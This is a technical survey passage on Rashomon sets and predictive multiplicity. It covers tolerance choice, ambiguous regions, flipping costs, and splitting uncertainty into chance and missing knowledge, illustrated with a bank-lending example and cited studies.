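The difference between training error and true error is usually much smaller than these bounds allow, partly because the bounds have to hold for every population, including the least favorable one.

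The union bound also adds up the classifiers' chances of failure as if they all failed on different samples. But two lending rules whose income cut-offs differ by a dollar make nearly the same mistakes, so a sample that misleads the bank about one will mislead it about the other. Katz-Samuels and colleagues note that developers of active-learning algorithms often replace the union bound with a tunable constant. This makes the tolerance smaller, but the right constant is hard to choose before seeing a lot of data.

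The proof loses more precision by treating the errors of $h^*$ and $h_0$ separately, although the bank measures both on the same loans. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify about 30% of 10,000 loans and disagree about only 100 of them. The other 9,900 loans can't affect the difference between their error rates, so the standard error of that difference is about 0.1 percentage points. If the bank had measured each classifier on a separate sample of 10,000 loans, the standard error would be about 0.65 points.

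*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) derives a tolerance that depends on the best classifier's error. When that error is close to zero, a hundred times as much data reduces the tolerance almost a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the bounds above.

### Choosing the tolerance in practice

*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) distinguishes between a tolerance chosen for practical reasons and one chosen for statistical reasons. A bank that would accept one more mistake per hundred loans has a practical tolerance of 1%, however much data it has. A statistical tolerance allows for the best classifier looking worse than the baseline by chance, so it shrinks as data accumulate. The proof that the best classifier is in the set relies on the statistical tolerance, so it doesn't apply if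 the bank sets $\epsilon$ at 1% when $2\sigma$ is 4.6%.

Besides theoretical bounds, Marx and colleagues suggest estimating the tolerance by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. These estimates can be much smaller than the bounds because the proof needs limits for only two classifiers, $h^*$ and $h_0$. The best classifier doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without a union bound, as in a proof in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). The baseline's error is harder to bound because the bank picked the baseline for its low training error. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) assumes that cross-validation can supply a limit $\xi$ on how far the baseline's true error exceeds its training error. The best classifier is then in the set if $\epsilon$ is at least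 $\xi$ plus the margin for a single classifier. With 10,000 loans, that margin is about 1.4% at 97.5% confidence, so if $\xi$ were 1%, a tolerance of 2.4% would be enough.

The smaller tolerance replaces part of the proof with an assumption. Cross-validation tests classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, not the baseline itself, so the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. The bootstrap is also an approximation, and can be a poor one when the sample is small. If $\xi$ is too low, the best classifier may be missing from the set, and the bank would not know.

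The bank could still have a full proof by choosing the baseline on one set of loans and measuring all errors on another. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply to both $h_0$ and $h^*$, and 10,000 held-out loans would give a tolerance of 2.7% for a class of any size. But a flexible class contains many classifiers that happen to do well on the held-out loans, so the bank might have to abstain on nearly everyone.

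Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks to read medical images for each of 20 combinations of data set and network design. They set the tolerance statistically, counting a network as equally good if the 95% confidence interval for its error overlapped that of the best of the 50. For breast ultrasound, with only 156 test images, the best network of one design misclassified 7.1% of them, and others could misclassify nearly 17.9% and still count as equally good. For blood cells, with 3,421 test images, the corresponding figures for another design were 0.6% and 1.3%. Only two of the 1,000 networks did not qualify as equally good.

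Those two were among 50 networks for abdominal scans. When Lockfisch and colleagues instead used a paired test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two networks gets right, 12% of the other networks in that group were still indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. So a paired test can make the set much smaller. However, both methods compare networks only with the best of the 50. They test whether the data are enough to distinguish two trained networks, and don't show that the set contains the best network in the class.

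A developer may also want the set to include every classifier with low enough true error, not just the best one, so that every case on which these classifiers conflict is flagged. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) calculates how far to raise the limit on training loss for this purpose. Its union bound covers only the classifiers that should be in the set, which may be far fewer than the whole class contains. The higher limit can also admit classifiers that don't belong in the set, and the bank will then abstain more often than it needs to.

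### How fast the region shrinks

With more data, $\sigma$ falls and inaccurate classifiers drop out of the set. How much this shrinks the ambiguous region depends on the disagreement coefficient $\theta$, which limits how much of the population a group of classifiers can dispute if each differs from the best one on only a small share of cases. With $\epsilon = 2\sigma$, the argument is:

1. Every classifier in the set has a true error of at most $L(h^*) + 4\sigma$. The tolerance accounts for $2\sigma$, and the differences between training and true error account for the rest.
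2. By the same counting as for the limit on discrepancy, such a classifier differs from $h^*$ on at most $2L(h^*) + 4\sigma$ of cases.
3. The region therefore covers at most $\theta\,(2L(h^*) + 4\sigma)$ of the population.

More data reduces only the $4\sigma$ term. To remove the other term, Wiener and El-Yaniv assume that classifiers with almost the lowest error also make almost the same predictions as $h^*$. This is true if the best possible rule is in the class and no case is almost equally likely to have either label.

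For example, suppose the bank chooses among 1,000 income cut-offs, and 90% of applicants at every income have the label that the best cut-off gives them. For every 100 predictions that another cut-off changes, about 90 become wrong and 10 become right, which adds 80 mistakes. A classifier with at most $4\sigma$ of extra error can therefore change at most $4\sigma/0.8 = 5\sigma$ of predictions. The coefficient for cut-offs is at most 2, so the region covers at most $10\sigma$ of applicants, which is 23% with 10,000 loans and 5% with 212,000.

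Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz show, however, that the coefficient of a finite class can be as large as the number of classifiers. This happens when each competitor disagrees with the best classifier on one case, a different one for each competitor, as in Hsu and Calmon's example, where all 1,000 points are ambiguous. If each point represented 0.1% of the population, then by Hoeffding's bound the bank would need about 21 million examples to reduce the tolerance to 0.1%. If the bank knew that one of the classifiers was perfect, it could discard any competitor after one mistake, and about 10,000 examples would very probably be enough to eliminate all the competitors.

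Sometimes no amount of data shrinks the region. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) explains that multiplicity caused by finite samples diminishes as the samples grow, but a tie between the best classifiers doesn't go away. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv construct a simple case, which can be illustrated with a bank whose applicants all repay. The bank has only two rules to choose from. One wrongly rejects the 10% of applicants with the lowest incomes and the other wrongly rejects the 10% with the highest, so the rules tie for best in the class. A pointwise-competitive system must match both, so it has to abstain on the 20% of applicants they disagree about, however much data it has. The disagreement coefficient is at most 1 here, so a low coefficient doesn't guarantee that the region will vanish. In the earlier example of 100 points with four best linear classifiers, the region always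 covers every point.

### Which errors remain outside the region

If the best classifier is in the set, every mistake outside the region is one that it would also make. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the more likely label for cases with features $x$. Where the set is unanimous, the probability of a mistake is

$$\big(1 - p(x)\big) + \big(2p(x) - 1\big) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[h^* \text{ gives } x \text{ the less likely label}\big]$$

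$\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is chance, which no rule using these features can avoid. The second is approximation error, which arises where the best classifier in the class predicts the less likely label. For example, if 90% of a group of applicants would repay and all the classifiers in the set reject the whole group, the error rate is 90%. Chance accounts for 10 percentage points of this and approximation error for the other 80.

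This proves the step that Ali and colleagues left unproved. If the class contains the best possible rule, there is no approximation error, and with a tolerance of at least $2\sigma$, all errors outside the region very probably come from chance. If the class doesn't contain that rule, agreement identifies only the decision of the best classifier in the class. A richer class might reduce the approximation error, but its larger VC dimension raises $\sigma$, so the bank would need more data to avoid abstaining more often.

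Even within the class, another classifier may have lower risk on the cases that get a prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that $h^*$ is the best classifier for the whole population, but not necessarily for those cases. A classifier that does better on them may be missing from the Rashomon set because it makes too many mistakes on the rest.

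## The view that the region mixes chance with missing knowledge

The guarantee about the best classifier covers cases on which all the accurate classifiers agree. A short calculation shows that a case can be disputed for two reasons. The outcome may be close to a coin toss, so that either label does about equally well, or there may be so few similar cases that getting all of them wrong hardly affects overall accuracy. A near coin toss is a matter of chance. Rarity often goes with missing knowledge, but a group can be a tiny share of a large data set and still contain plenty of examples.

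### What it costs to flip a prediction

Suppose a bank groups past borrowers with the same features into cells and can choose a label for each cell separately. Borrowers who repaid have the label +. One cell holds a share $w$ of all borrowers, and a share $\eta$ of the people in it repaid. The baseline classifier gives every cell its majority label.

1. Predicting + for the cell is wrong for a share $w(1-\eta)$ of all borrowers, and predicting − is wrong for a share $w\eta$.
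2. Flipping the cell's label therefore adds $w|2\eta - 1|$ to the error.
3. Flipping other cells as well can't reduce the error, because they already have their majority labels. So the most accurate classifier that contradicts the baseline in this cell changes nothing else.

The cell is therefore in the ambiguous region exactly when

$$w\,|2\eta - 1| \le \epsilon$$

The next table applies this to three cells with a tolerance of 1%.

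| Cell | Share of borrowers | Share who repaid | Cost of flipping | Ambiguous? | Errors with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, near-even | 20% | 52% | 0.8% | yes | 48% |
| Rare, clear | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | yes | 0% |
| Common, noisy | 20% | 70% | 8% | no | 30% |

With 10,000 past loans, the tolerance allows 100 extra mistakes. Flipping the near-even cell makes 1,040 correct predictions wrong and 960 wrong ones correct, a net increase of 80 mistakes. Flipping the rare cell adds 50 mistakes and flipping the noisy cell adds 800.

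The bank knows a good deal about both ambiguous cells. The near-even cell has 2,000 borrowers, enough to estimate their repayment rate to within about two percentage points. The rare cell has 50 borrowers, all of whom repaid. If the true repayment rate were 94% or lower, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 50 repaying. A bank that withheld predictions in the ambiguous region would make none for the rare cell, where the baseline has never been wrong, but would still make them for the noisy cell, where it is wrong 30% of the time.

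Ali and colleagues expected classifiers to disagree wherever data are lacking, and in this calculation they do. Any cell with at most 1% of the borrowers is ambiguous, whatever its labels are. This includes a cell with only three past borrowers, but also a cell with 100 borrowers who all repaid.

Real classifiers have less freedom to choose labels than the formula assumes. A linear classifier usually can't relabel one group without also relabeling its neighbors, which may make the flip add more errors. It can also be forced into mistakes that a free choice of labels would avoid, as in the example of 100 points with four best classifiers. The formula ignores these limits to isolate the effects of chance and rarity.

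### More data and a fixed tolerance

If the bank collected a million loans in the same proportions, flipping each cell's label would add the same error as in the table, so both cells would remain ambiguous. The rare cell would have 5,000 borrowers, all of whom repaid, but flipping its label would still add only 0.5 percentage points to the error. The bank would know the repayment rate in the near-even cell to within about a quarter of a percentage point, so it could be sure that + is the better label there.

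This conflicts with part of *Why are there many equally good models?*, which groups noise with small samples as statistical causes of multiplicity, whose effects vanish as data accumulate. That is right for a statistical tolerance, which shrinks as the sample grows. But the paper defines the Rashomon set with a given tolerance $\epsilon$, and if $\epsilon$ stays at 1%, the effect of noise in the near-even cell never goes away.

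For a single cell, one can work out roughly what tolerance would match the bank's actual doubt. A cell with $m$ borrowers gives an estimate of $2\eta - 1$ with a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the better label is in doubt when $|2\eta - 1|$ is below about $2/\sqrt{m}$. If there are $n$ borrowers in all, then $m = wn$, and the condition becomes

$$w\,|2\eta - 1| < 2\sqrt{w/n}$$

With 10,000 loans, the right-hand side is about 0.9% for a cell with a fifth of the borrowers and 0.14% for the rare cell. A tolerance $\epsilon$ of 1% is therefore about right for the large cell but seven times too high for the rare one. With a million loans, both figures are ten times smaller. No single value of $\epsilon$ can separate known from unknown labels in cells of every size.

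### Conflict when every probability is known

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which missing knowledge plays no part. Their baseline is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses each person's true probability $p$ of a + label to predict the more likely label. They compute every other classifier's expected accuracy from the same probabilities, so they don't have to estimate anything from a sample. Their Rashomon set contains every labeling of the $N$ people in the data that has an expected accuracy within $\epsilon$ of the baseline's.

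Each person is then a separate cell, and flipping one prediction costs $|2p-1|/N$. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of 2%, this is never more than a twentieth of what the tolerance allows. Everyone is therefore in the ambiguous region, which makes the yes-or-no definition useless here. Dai and colleagues instead calculate each person's obscurity, the share of the set that contradicts the baseline. Write $c = |2p - 1|$ for how far the person's odds are from even. As $N$ grows, the share approaches

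$$q(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Cc}}$$

$C$ depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$ and on how $c$ is distributed in the population. It is the value at which the flips, on average, increase the loss by exactly $\epsilon$. A smaller tolerance makes $C$ larger and flips rarer.

For example, if $c$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 2%, $C$ is about 6.4. The formula then gives the following shares.

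| True probability of + | Models that contradict the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% |

The average over the population is about 11%. Dai and colleagues applied their formula to three real data sets, using logistic regression to estimate the unknown true probabilities. At the same tolerance, a randomly chosen model flipped 12% of predictions in German credit records, 7% in the Adult census data and 5% in a set of health records.

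All of this disagreement exists even though the probabilities are treated as known. Adding more people to the data wouldn't reduce it, because the formula already describes the limit of large $N$. Dai and colleagues also prove that, in this limit, the average model in the set is less accurate than the baseline by almost exactly $\epsilon$. With enough data, a developer could therefore tell that the typical model in the set is worse than the baseline, and it is included because the developer has decided to tolerate the difference.

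The result applies to the largest possible set, and ordinary training could never produce many of the models in it. Such a model might approve one applicant and reject another with nearly the same features. A restricted class has to treat similar people alike, which brings back the effect of group size. Who is affected also depends on how a developer searches the set. At a tolerance of 0.4% on the German records, random sampling flipped predictions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men, while the model that equalized approval rates within the same tolerance flipped them for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. The true probabilities were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the developer's aim.

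### Adding noise to the labels

If disagreement partly reflects chance, adding chance to the labels should increase it. Suppose we flip each label with probability $\rho < 1/2$. In a cell where a share $\eta$ of labels was positive, the expected share becomes $\eta(1-\rho) + (1-\eta)\rho$. Substituting this into the formula multiplies the error added by flipping the cell's prediction by $1 - 2\rho$.

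If a cell contains 2% of the borrowers and 90% of them repaid, reversing the prediction for that cell raises the error rate by 1.6 percentage points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the cell is outside the ambiguous region. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces that increase to 0.96 points, so the cell becomes ambiguous even though the number of borrowers and the hypothesis class haven't changed.

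The same factor applies to any pair of classifiers. A classifier with error $R$ has an expected error of $\rho + (1-2\rho)R$ on the noisy labels. If two classifiers have errors of 10% and 14%, flipping 20% of the labels raises these to 26% and 28.4%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. The better classifier's error rises more because it has more correct predictions that flipped labels can turn into errors. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves every gap, so a tolerance of 1% admits the classifiers that would have needed a tolerance of 2% on the original data.

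This also explains why the ambiguous region stayed in place when Ali and colleagues added noise to their artificial data. Each dense cluster held 45% of the points, and 95% of those had the same label, so flipping the predictions for one cluster raised the error rate by about 0.41. Even at the highest noise level, 20%, the increase was about 0.24, twelve times their tolerance, so the noise was too weak to make these clusters ambiguous.

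*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* tested the effect on 12 real data sets, using sparse decision trees with a depth of up to four. It randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels in each data set, or fewer if flipping 25% would have brought the best tree's accuracy down to 50%. It repeated each noise level 25 times and used TreeFARMS to list every good tree each time.

On average, the number of good trees rose with noise, as did the number of distinct patterns of predictions they made. Data sets that were hard to predict from the start, such as COMPAS, had more good trees than easy ones, such as a set of car evaluations. A larger Rashomon set doesn't always contain more conflict, as Apicella and colleagues found, so the most relevant result concerns what the paper calls pattern diversity, the average share of points on which two patterns differ. Pattern diversity is roughly one minus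 the average self-consistency, except that each distinct pattern counts once, however many trees produce it.

Diversity increased with noise on most of the data sets. It stayed about the same on FICO and Bar, probably because their labels were already very noisy.

The paper also proves an upper limit on diversity that rises with the error of the best classifier. With a tolerance of 1%, the limit is about 22% if the best classifier is wrong on 10% of cases and about 45% if it is wrong on 30%. There is no matching lower limit, so the proof does not rule out noisy data with little disagreement. The claim that noise increases conflict therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

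Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set through the developer's choices. According to the paper, noisier labels make a classifier's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so results on training data become a worse guide to results on new data. Developers notice this when they validate their models and switch to simpler ones, such as shallower trees. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models perform nearly as well as the best one, which the experiments confirmed on 19 data sets.

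Chance and missing knowledge are therefore not independent. If noise shrinks the accuracy gap between two classifiers to 60% of its former size, the bank needs about 2.8 times as many loans to tell which is better. A larger sample and a smaller tolerance could remove some of the extra disagreement in noisy data. The rest comes from keeping the tolerance fixed while the real differences between classifiers shrink.

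### Scores near the threshold

A person whose chance of repaying is close to 50% should get scores close to 0.5, where a small difference between models can change the label. On artificial data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found the most conflict for points that were both unusual and close to the decision boundary. This matches the two factors in the flipping cost, since unusual points belong to small groups and points near the boundary tend to have nearly even odds. The paper also found more conflict in data sets whose two labels were harder to separate.

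Cavus looked for the same pattern in nine credit data sets. For each, an automated tool trained up to 20 models of several kinds, including neural networks and combinations of decision trees. The Rashomon set consisted of the models that came within 5% of the best one on a standard measure of how well they ranked applicants. Cavus defined a model's confidence as its score for the label it predicts, so scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as 90% confidence. The models almost never contradicted the best model where their average confidence was above 90%, but between 50% and 80% of them did near the threshold.

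If half the models gave an applicant a score of 0.05 and the other half 0.95, their average confidence would be 95%, yet half of them would contradict the best model. Cavus found almost no disagreement at that level of confidence, so such splits must have been rare in these data, and most of the conflict was between models that were individually unsure.

Some of the disagreement came from how the models scaled their scores, not from the applicants. Two models can rank applicants in the same order while one gives everyone a higher score than the other. With a threshold of 0.5, they disagree about every applicant whom one scores above 0.5 and the other below, although neither is better at telling applicants apart. Cavus tested this by calibrating the models, which means adjusting their scores to match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 have the predicted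 outcome. The next table shows the average share of models that contradicted the best one before and after three kinds of calibration. Platt scaling and beta calibration fit smooth curves to the scores, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps.

| Applicants | Before | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the more common outcome | 6.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
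| With the rarer outcome | 13.8% | 8.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% |

For applicants with the more common outcome, calibration removed about two thirds of the disagreement. Calibration added no information about any individual, so that part of the disagreement came from how the models scaled their scores. The ambiguous region therefore reflects differences in score scaling as well as chance and missing knowledge.

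Calibration can also increase disagreement. It did so in the two data sets whose models were already well calibrated, and it made the scores worse too. These data sets had only 1,000 and 1,319 applicants, which left 200 to 264 for fitting the adjustment. Cavus attributes the result to overfitting, mainly by the more flexible methods. A developer who calibrates before measuring disagreement therefore needs enough held-out data to fit the adjustment.

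The position of the threshold matters too. *Navigating the Rashomon Set* studies models from a randomized training procedure and relates their ambiguity to their residuals, especially large ones. A residual is normally the difference between a true label and a model's score. The paper proposes a way to choose the threshold and a modified training loss, and reports less ambiguity on five data sets with a small loss of accuracy.

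To see why the threshold can have this effect, suppose that each model's score for a person is always within 0.05 of the models' average. Then only people whose average score is within 0.05 of the threshold can get conflicting labels. If 20% of applicants have average scores between 0.45 and 0.55 but only 5% have average scores between 0.60 and 0.70, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 lowers the largest share of applicants who could get conflicting labels from 20% to 5%, even though the bank has learned nothing new about them. Whether a case is ambiguous therefore depends on the decision the bank has to make as well as on the evidence.

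### Separating the two with scores

Labels alone can't show which disputed cases are near coin tosses. Suppose ten models score two applicants. For the first, five models give a score of 0.48 and five give 0.52. For the second, five give 0.05 and five give 0.95. The labels split five to five in both cases, so measures based on votes give the same result for both applicants. But all ten models put the first applicant's odds at about even, while for the second, five confidently predict one outcome and five confidently predict the other.

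A common way to express this difference uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a label that is + with probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is one bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces the method to work by David MacKay in 1992 and later researchers. With $M$ models that give scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and an average score $\bar p$, it divides the total uncertainty into two parts:

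$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The average entropy measures how unsure the models are individually, and researchers usually treat it as the aleatoric part. They treat the remainder, which is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, as the epistemic part. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) explains that this remainder is large when the models give clearly different probabilities and zero when they all agree. Rashomon capacity is the largest value, in bits, that the remainder can reach when the weight given to each model is free to vary.

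The table gives the results for the two applicants and three others.

| Scores from ten models | Votes | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.48, five at 0.52 | 5–5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Five at 0.30, five at 0.70 | 5–5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Five at 0.05, five at 0.95 | 5–5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| One at 0.05, nine at 0.95 | 1–9 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Ten at 0.70 | 0–10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

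The first three applicants have the same total of one bit. For the first, nearly all of it is average entropy, so if the models are right, finding the best model wouldn't help the bank predict the outcome. For the third, disagreement accounts for 0.71 bits, and finding out which five models are right would settle most of the question. The fourth applicant has far fewer dissenting votes than the first but much more disagreement by this measure. (Another proposal, *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, pairs a score for disagreement between models with one for disagreement between neighboring points.)

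The bank could use the split to sort the cases in its ambiguous region. If average entropy makes up most of a case's total, the bank could accept the risk or look for a new feature. High disagreement is a reason to collect more examples or examine the models.

### When disagreement is not missing knowledge

The split between chance and missing knowledge depends on which models are used. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes that with only one model, the disagreement is always zero, however little the model has learned. A Rashomon set can produce the opposite error. In the rare cell where all 50 borrowers repaid, some accurate classifiers may give a score of 0.95 and others 0.05. Both kinds of classifier are within the tolerance because the cell holds only 0.5% of the data. If half the models give each score, the formula gives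 0.71 bits of disagreement, although the records leave almost no doubt about the right label.

Measuring performance by the scores instead of the labels doesn't fix this. The logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but giving these borrowers a score of 0.05 instead of 0.95 raises the average loss over the data set by only about 0.015. The model would still be within a tolerance of 0.02.

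A Bayesian posterior handles the cell differently because it weights each model by how probable the model makes the observed labels. Each repayment divides the weight of a model with a score of 0.05 by 19, relative to a model with a score of 0.95. After 50 repayments, the relative weight has fallen by a factor of about $10^{64}$, so the low-scoring model's disagreement has almost no effect. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* describes mutual information as a fundamentally Bayesian quantity, since it requires a probability for each model. A developer who applies the formula to a Rashomon set with equal weights is assuming those probabilities.

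Researchers have also criticized mutual information as a measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several faults found in earlier work. One is that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. When models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that every probability is equally plausible, it is only about 0.28 bits, well under half its value for the five-to-five split between 0.05 and 0.95. Another is that the same difference in scores produces a higher value near the ends of the scale. An even split between 0.05 and 0.15 gives almost three times as much mutual information as one between 0.45 and 0.55.

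The paper prefers to divide the variance of the label:

$$\bar p(1 - \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the scores, which depends only on how far apart they are. For scores of 0.05 and 0.95 it is 0.2025 out of a total of 0.25, or 81%, compared with 71% by entropy. For scores of 0.48 and 0.52 it is nearly zero. So both methods separate the two applicants clearly, and the choice between methods matters more for cases in between. Changing the formula doesn't help with the rare cell, though, because the conflicting scores of 0.05 and 0.95 are still there. The paper also reports that existing estimates of mutual information do little better than guessing once the outcomes themselves are noisy. Loans and rearrests are noisy outcomes, so a bank should check the split between chance and missing knowledge on data with known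 probabilities before relying on it.

Even a correct estimate may not show whether more data would help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no definition of epistemic uncertainty can both equal mutual information and be the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The proof uses an outcome that depends on a hidden fact that the usual data contain no information about. For example, suppose a bank has always rejected applicants without a credit history, and that either all of them would repay or none would. Two models may fit every past loan equally well and give opposite predictions for these applicants. Their disagreement stays at one full bit however many ordinary loans the bank adds to its records, but a single loan to someone without a credit history would remove it.

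## The view that agreement can hide ignorance and error

In the example of applicants without a credit history, the bank could tell that something was missing from its records because its two models contradicted each other. If it had trained both models in the same way, they might well have made the same prediction for these applicants, even though the bank had no evidence for it. Some researchers therefore regard agreement among trained models as weak evidence that a prediction is reliable. The models may share a mistake, or their training may lead them all to the same guess about cases that the data don't cover.

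### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues list five reasons why a trained model's estimate can differ from the true probabilities. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No model in the class matches the true probabilities | The bank uses a linear model, but defaults are most common at middle incomes |
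| Estimation bias | Trained models miss the best model in the class in the same direction, on average | A penalty on large weights makes every model underrate missed payments |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample would have produced a different model | Another 10,000 borrowers would have moved the income cut-off |
| Procedural uncertainty | The same data produce a different model when the random choices in training change | A new random seed changes some predictions |
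| Distributional uncertainty | New cases differ from the training cases | A recession begins after the bank has trained its model |

Comparing models can reveal data and procedural uncertainty because both make models differ. Approximation error and estimation bias remain even in the average of all the models a procedure could produce, so comparing those models cannot reveal either one. A deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, reveals only procedural uncertainty.

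Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention than approximation error, because large neural networks can approximate almost any function. Estimation bias comes from limited data and from regularization, which keeps a flexible model from memorizing its training cases. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, by contrast, assumes that some model in the class gives exactly the true probabilities, which rules out approximation error.

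### How shared error turns into apparent noise

A standard result in statistics, the bias-variance decomposition, separates errors that models share from errors that differ between them. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the outcome for a case, $\hat p$ a trained model's estimate of it, and $\bar p$ the average estimate over all possible training samples and random choices. Jiménez and colleagues write the expected loss as

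$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{D(p, \bar p)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $H$ measures the randomness of the outcome and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f - \bar f)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]$$

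where $f$ is the true average outcome, $\hat f$ is the prediction, $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose a certain taxi trip takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the models' predictions average 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of half a minute, the expected squared error is $4 + 25 + 0.25 = 29.25$. Only the 0.25 shows up as disagreement.

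The other 25 can end up in the estimate of the noise. Networks of this kind often predict both an average $\hat f$ and a variance $s$, and training minimizes

$$\frac{(y - \hat f)^2}{2s} + \frac{\ln s}{2}$$

For a fixed $\hat f$, the best $s$ is the average squared error, $\sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2$. A network that predicts 15 minutes for the taxi trip would therefore learn a variance of $4 + 25 = 29$ and output it as the randomness of traffic.

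Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. The true curve is $\sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, which swings up and down seven or eight times between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$ and then falls smoothly. The noise has variance $x^4$, so it is close to zero on the left and large on the right. In a sample of 100 points, only about 18 fall below $x = 0.4$ to trace the swings.

On the left, the networks in a deep ensemble missed the true curve but agreed closely with one another. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was therefore low there, and its noise estimate included the missed swings. To measure the variation the ensemble left out, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 reference networks, using ten random seeds on each of 20 fresh samples. The table shows averages over the test points.

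| Training points | Ensemble variance | Reference variance | Ensemble bias | Error in the ensemble's noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.147 | 0.235 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.122 |

With 100 training points, the ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance. The ensemble's standard deviation, which is in the same units as the bias, was only about 0.08. Training each network on a different random part of the data didn't help; the variance was then 0.006. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying the data revealed much more disagreement among decision trees, so the benefit may depend on the kind of model.

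The reference networks also shared errors, with an average bias of 0.084 at 100 points. More data reduced the average bias, but in the difficult region the networks' predictions grew closer together while still far from the true curve.

The effect looked milder in records of New York taxi trips. The models learned to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration from 1% of about 1.2 million training trips. The ensemble's variance averaged 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 for 500 reference networks trained on 100 separate subsets. Its average noise estimate, 0.1222, was within 0.0004 of the reference value. But that value came from five networks of the same kind trained on all the trips, so any error that such networks share would affect both figures. Overestimates for some trips can also cancel underestimates for others in an average, and Jiménez and colleagues found a larger gap where the models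 were less accurate.

They advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data. The lower-bound advice suits deep ensembles better than some other methods. One of these is the Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible weights around one trained network. On the artificial data with 100 points, it gave a variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the reference value.

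### Shared errors in other ensembles

*Wrong Together* (2026) directly measured shared bias in an ensemble of pretrained models that estimated how people in different countries would answer questions. For the test countries, the estimated shares of people choosing each answer were off by 0.194 on average. Subtracting the ensemble's average error on the same question in seven other countries reduced this to 0.129, while subtracting its error on unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. The models therefore made similar errors on the same question across countries.

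Disagreement between the models detected errors in estimated differences better than errors in the estimates themselves. Shared bias would produce this pattern, because an error that affects two estimates equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Agreement can also persist when the new cases differ from the training data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that pass information along the links of a graph. On classification tasks, the uncertainty due to disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of the possible maximum. Even when a shift in the data increased errors, the ensemble's loss was less than 3% lower than a single network's.

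*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports an experiment with five networks that differed only in their random seeds and predicted how an environment would change in response to actions. The correlation between the networks' disagreement and their errors was 0.678 under conditions like those in training, but 0.027 when the actions were random. So if a bank tested disagreement as a sign of error only on its usual applicants, a good result might not carry over to new kinds of applicants.

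### A hidden bit that the data never reveal

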